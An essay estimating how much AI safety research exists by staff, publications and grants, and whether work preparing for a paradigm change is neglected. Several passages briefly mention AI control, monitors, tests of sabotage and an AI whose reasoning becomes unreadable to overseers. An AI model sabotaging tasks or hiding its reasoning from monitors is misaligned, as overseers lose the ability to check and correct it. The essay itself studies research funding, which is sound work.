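To find out whether donors with AI wealth neglect research on a paradigm change, somebody would first have to measure how much of that research exists. Several people have counted the field's staff, papers or money, but their totals differ widely, and nobody recorded which course of AI development each project was meant to address.

### People

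In September 2025 a researcher listed AI safety organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each one had. The totals were about 600 people in technical research, at 68 organisations, and about 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same researcher's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The agent foundations groups had eight people between them, and a group working on other theory had four, so theorists made up about 2% of the technical staff. Byrnes was the only person in the category for brain-like AI.

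This method misses people who study AI safety outside the listed organisations, such as in a mathematics department, and a few missing people could change the share of a category as small as theory. The figures for the organisations themselves can also be wrong. A member of a Berkeley research group said its figure of 10 should have been about 18, and a member of a Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on relevant topics.

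Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* starts from published work instead and covers the year to the end of November 2025. The reviewers collected more than 3,000 links, used language models to help filter them, and checked the results by hand. They sorted about 800 links into some 70 research agendas, spending about two hours on each agenda. The review initially listed three works by AE Studio under titles that a language model had apparently made up. The reviewers corrected the titles after a commenter complained.

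Arb Research also estimated how many people work full-time on most of the agendas. The largest is "iterative alignment", which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its training and outputs. More than 500 people work on it, mostly at AI companies. The count of organisations included only 90 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta combined. Most of the difference is probably staff who train commercial models to behave well, whom only Arb Research counted as alignment researchers.

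The estimates for all the agendas add up to roughly 1,600 to 3,400 people, but this total counts some people more than once. Byrnes, for example, appears under both brain-like AI and the safety of reinforcement learning.

A newer count may be more complete. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a project for MATS that aims to find every organisation working on AI safety and estimate each one's staff and yearly spending. A contractor gathered the data in spring 2026, mostly from public information, and expected MATS to publish the results later that year.

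The contractor's notes show several ways such counts go wrong. One person had a senior position at four organisations, because people who fund a new group often become its advisers. Contractors, including the one doing the counting, did not appear in the count. A programme for young researchers devoted perhaps 10–25% of its effort to AI and the rest to subjects such as climate and global health. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion and had an estimated 50 employees, but had published only a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. Counting all 50 as safety researchers would add about four times as many people as the 12 theorists in the 2025 count.

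### Papers and money

Arb Research lists 21 recent published safety works from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. Nearly all the titles concern language models or the networks behind them, with subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or testing whether it would sabotage a task. Much of OpenAI's public safety work appears in the long reports it releases with its models. These lists are weak evidence of how the companies' researchers spend their time, since a company may keep unusual or commercially valuable work private.

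Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. The companies keep their safety budgets mostly secret. Google DeepMind reported spending £1.3 billion in 2024, but that figure excludes most of its costs, such as the computing power for its Gemini models, and doesn't show how much went to safety.

Philanthropic grants are easier to count. Estimated yearly spending on AI safety rose from about $9 million in 2017 to about $40 million in 2019. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million. Manifund's *Trace* database uses public sources to list AI safety grants by funder and recipient. It should make totals easier to check, but those sources can be late or incomplete, and grants don't include what companies spend on their own researchers.

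Fortune (2025) reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field who studies tech culture, documented hundreds of groups that want to strictly regulate advanced AI or halt its development. She argued that much of their money came from a few donors connected with effective altruism, who had given a combined total of more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her total covers several years of giving to both research and campaigns, so it can't be compared with one year of research grants. It also shows little about funding for unexpected scenarios, since a few donors could support either a narrow or a varied set of projects.

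In a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations. He focused on advocacy and animals' interests, partly because he thought other grantmakers were already looking for neglected technical research. He quickly estimated that work to get safety measures adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research. But he made no serious attempt to measure the volume of research, so his report can't show whether theory is neglected relative to other research.

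An organisation's share of the field can look very different depending on whether people or money is counted. Redwood Research had ten people in the 2025 count, or 1.6% of the technical staff, but Stan reports that it runs on a $36 million grant. The grant equals about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, though it may cover several years. Theory's share of the field also depends on what is counted.

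| Measure | Theory | Whole field or programme | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at technical safety organisations, 2025 | 12 | 620 | 2% |
| Estimated people, by research agenda, 2025 | 14–73 | about 1,600–3,400 | 0.4–4% |
| Published works, by research agenda, 2025 | 65 | about 770 | 8% |
| Coefficient Giving's expected commitments, 2026 | $160 million | more than $1 billion | up to 16% |

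The second row leaves out agent foundations because Arb Research gave no estimate of its size. Theory has a larger share in the third row partly because theorists write many short posts, while company staff may spend a year improving a model without publishing anything. The last row counts the whole grant to Resolution as theory, although the organisation also plans experiments. Theory could accurately be described as 1% or 16% of the field, depending on the measure.

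### Topics and scenarios

All of these counts sort work by its subject or method, but a funder interested in surprises needs to know how useful each project would be if AI developed in an unexpected way. The subject is a poor guide to this, because researchers can study deception in ways that work only on language models or in ways that would work on almost any AI.

Arb Research comes close to sorting research by scenario. Its reviewers recorded a "target case" for many agendas, from optimistic to worst-case, but these labels describe how difficult alignment might turn out to be. They labeled both brain-like AI safety and AI control "worst-case". AI control means getting useful work from an AI that may be trying to cause harm, while using rules and monitors to stop it from doing so, and researchers test it on today's language models. A list of all the worst-case research would therefore mix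 preparation for the expected scenario with preparation for a paradigm change.

The review's descriptions make the assumed scenario clear for a few agendas, but not for most others. Its reasoning for iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that language models might scale up to general AI and that progress will be smooth. High-Actuation Spaces, by contrast, starts from the possibility that future AI will run on something very different from today's hardware and mathematics, such as chips modelled on the brain. Its researchers expect many current methods for reading and steering a network to fail on such a system, so they want to describe an AI's goals in a way that doesn't depend on how it is built. Between one and ten people work on this agenda.

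The lack of data also makes it hard to settle disputes about timing. Dickens thinks much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, while forecasts give a 25–75% chance that it will arrive within five to ten years. But Ord thinks the field already leans strongly towards early AI. Both could be right if researchers expect AI soon but choose projects that take a long time to have an effect. To check, somebody would have to record when each project is likely to produce something usable.

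### An illustrative classification

The table below shows what a classification by scenario might look like. The headcounts are Arb Research's estimates, but the ratings are untested examples.

| Research area | People | Dependence on language models | Readiness if takeoff were abrupt | Usefulness on the main line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | 10–100 | High | Medium | High |
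| AI control | 5–50 | Medium | High | High |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | 100 or more | Low | High | High |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | Low | Low | Medium |
| Brain-like AI safety | 1–5 | Low | Low | Low |

Guaranteed-safe AI systems produce outputs, such as computer code, with a guarantee that they meet a precise safety standard. The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the world, which is very hard to get right outside narrow tasks. This area therefore has a low readiness rating in the table, though someone who expects AI to build such models quickly might rate it higher.

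Reasonable people could disagree about most of the rows. One might rate tests of dangerous abilities low for dependence, because a tester can give the same task to any AI that can attempt it. Another might rate them high, because researchers have learned what the scores mean only from language models. People could disagree about AI control for a similar reason. The idea of limiting and watching an untrusted system is very general, but most of the evidence that it works comes from language models, and the monitors are often language models themselves.

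The share of people whose work could survive a paradigm change depends heavily on these two ratings. It is 77% of the people in the table if neither control nor tests of dangerous abilities depend on language models, and 24% if both do. These figures assume that 100 people work on the tests and that every other area has the number of people in the middle of its range.

Readiness is just as debatable. Developers already monitor written reasoning, so in one sense the method is ready now. But it could stop working early in a takeoff if the AI began to reason in a form that people can't read. For brain-like AI, people could dispute the "low" in the last column, because research on human social instincts might give developers ideas for training language models.

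A funder who wanted a more rigorous count could ask two people to rate the same 200 grants separately. If each marked half the grants as independent of language models, they would agree on about half by chance, so 75% agreement would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. It would also help to replace labels with estimates, such as the fraction of a project's results that would remain useful after a paradigm change, because two people who chose "medium" might have had 20% and 60% in mind.

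### How much work does not depend on current models

Theory research would not necessarily survive a paradigm change. One of Arb Research's theory agendas looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Another, on corrigibility, assumes that labs will probably build general AI with methods similar to today's. Some research outside theory, including work on agents that learn from rewards, depends less on language models.

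A narrow definition would include only agendas that plan for a substantially different kind of AI. The clearest examples in Arb Research's review are brain-like AI safety and High-Actuation Spaces, which together have 2 to 15 people, less than 1% of the total across all agendas. A broad definition could include brain-like AI safety, guaranteed-safe AI, reinforcement learning safety, Yoshua Bengio's plan for an AI that explains the world without acting in it, and all the theory agendas with a headcount estimate. Together these have 46 to 258 people, or roughly 1% to 14% of the total.

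Both figures may be too low. The reviewers admit that they mostly found work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. Early research on an unfamiliar kind of AI is less likely to meet that standard, and someone thinking about it alone may have published nothing. The review also predates most of the field's 2026 grants. Even so, the number of people preparing for a particular new kind of AI would have to be many times the estimate to reach 5% of the field.

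Preparation for an abrupt takeoff needs a separate estimate, because a takeoff that began with language models would need finished tools more than theory. According to Arb Research, at least 100 people work on safeguards that detect and block harmful behaviour while a model is running, and at least 15 more work on AI control and the monitoring of written reasoning. Preparation for an abrupt takeoff may therefore be less neglected than preparation for a paradigm change. It is unclear whether such tools would work against an AI that was improving every week.

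### Whether a small share is too small

One percent of the field's effort could be enough to prepare for a paradigm change. Under the marginal-value rule, the right share depends on how likely the change is, how much research transfers between scenarios, and how quickly returns diminish.

Let p be the probability of the surprise, d the effort already spent on dedicated work, m the effort already spent on the main line, and t the fraction of main-line work that transfers. If returns are logarithmic, success matters equally in both scenarios and dedicated work is useless on the main line, the next unit does more good on dedicated work only when

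t < p − (1 − p) × d / m

The table gives the highest level of transfer at which dedicated work still has the advantage.

| Dedicated work's share of effort | 5% chance of the surprise | 20% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| 2% | 3% | 18% | 29% |
| 14% | never has the advantage | 7% | 19% |

When the share is very small, the limit is almost the same as the probability of the surprise. Finding out whether the true share is 0.5% or 2% would take a lot of work and move the limit by only one or two percentage points. Better estimates of transfer would be much more useful. If the field has spent 98 units on the main line and 2 on dedicated work, a transfer of just 10% means main-line research has supplied 9.8 units of preparation for the surprise, nearly five times as much as the dedicated work.

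Researchers could partly measure how well alignment methods transfer before a new kind of AI arrives. They could take 20 methods that work on language models, try them on a very different system, such as an agent that learned to play games without any human text, and record how many still work. The result might not hold for the next kind of AI, but it would be better than a guess.

The case for spending more on dedicated work is also weaker if returns diminish slowly, because a tiny share is strong evidence of neglect only if the first units of work achieve far more than later ones. Suppose dedicated work has a 2% share, no work transfers between it and the main line, and the surprise has a 20% chance. With logarithmic returns, the next unit does about 12 times as much good on dedicated work as on the main line. If returns diminish as slowly as in the figure for GiveWell's grants (η = 0.375),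 it does only about 8% more good.

Dickens uses a similar argument about animals. He supposes that an AI aligned with human values would have an 80% chance of being good for animals and a 20% chance of being bad for them. Work on preventing the bad outcome gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, and cost-effectiveness may fall in proportion to the amount spent. He concludes that the next dollar would do more good if spent on this work than on AI safety.

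The argument is reasonable if, at equal spending, a dollar makes equally good progress on either problem. But if progress on AI and animals is ten times harder, the next dollar would do more good there only if that problem's funding were below 2% of AI safety's, not 20%. The same applies to brain-like AI, on which Byrnes's progress has been slow.

There is a stronger case that AI safety as a whole gets too little money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending about 5% of national income each year, or roughly $1.5 trillion in the United States, depending on how well the spending works. Even if the money could remove only a hundredth of the risk, it would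 be worth spending $15 billion a year, more than philanthropists have ever given to AI safety in total.

That calculation supports a larger budget but doesn't show how to divide it. With logarithmic returns, only the proportions matter, so if the field spent ten times as much on everything, dedicated work would be as neglected, or as well funded, as it is now.
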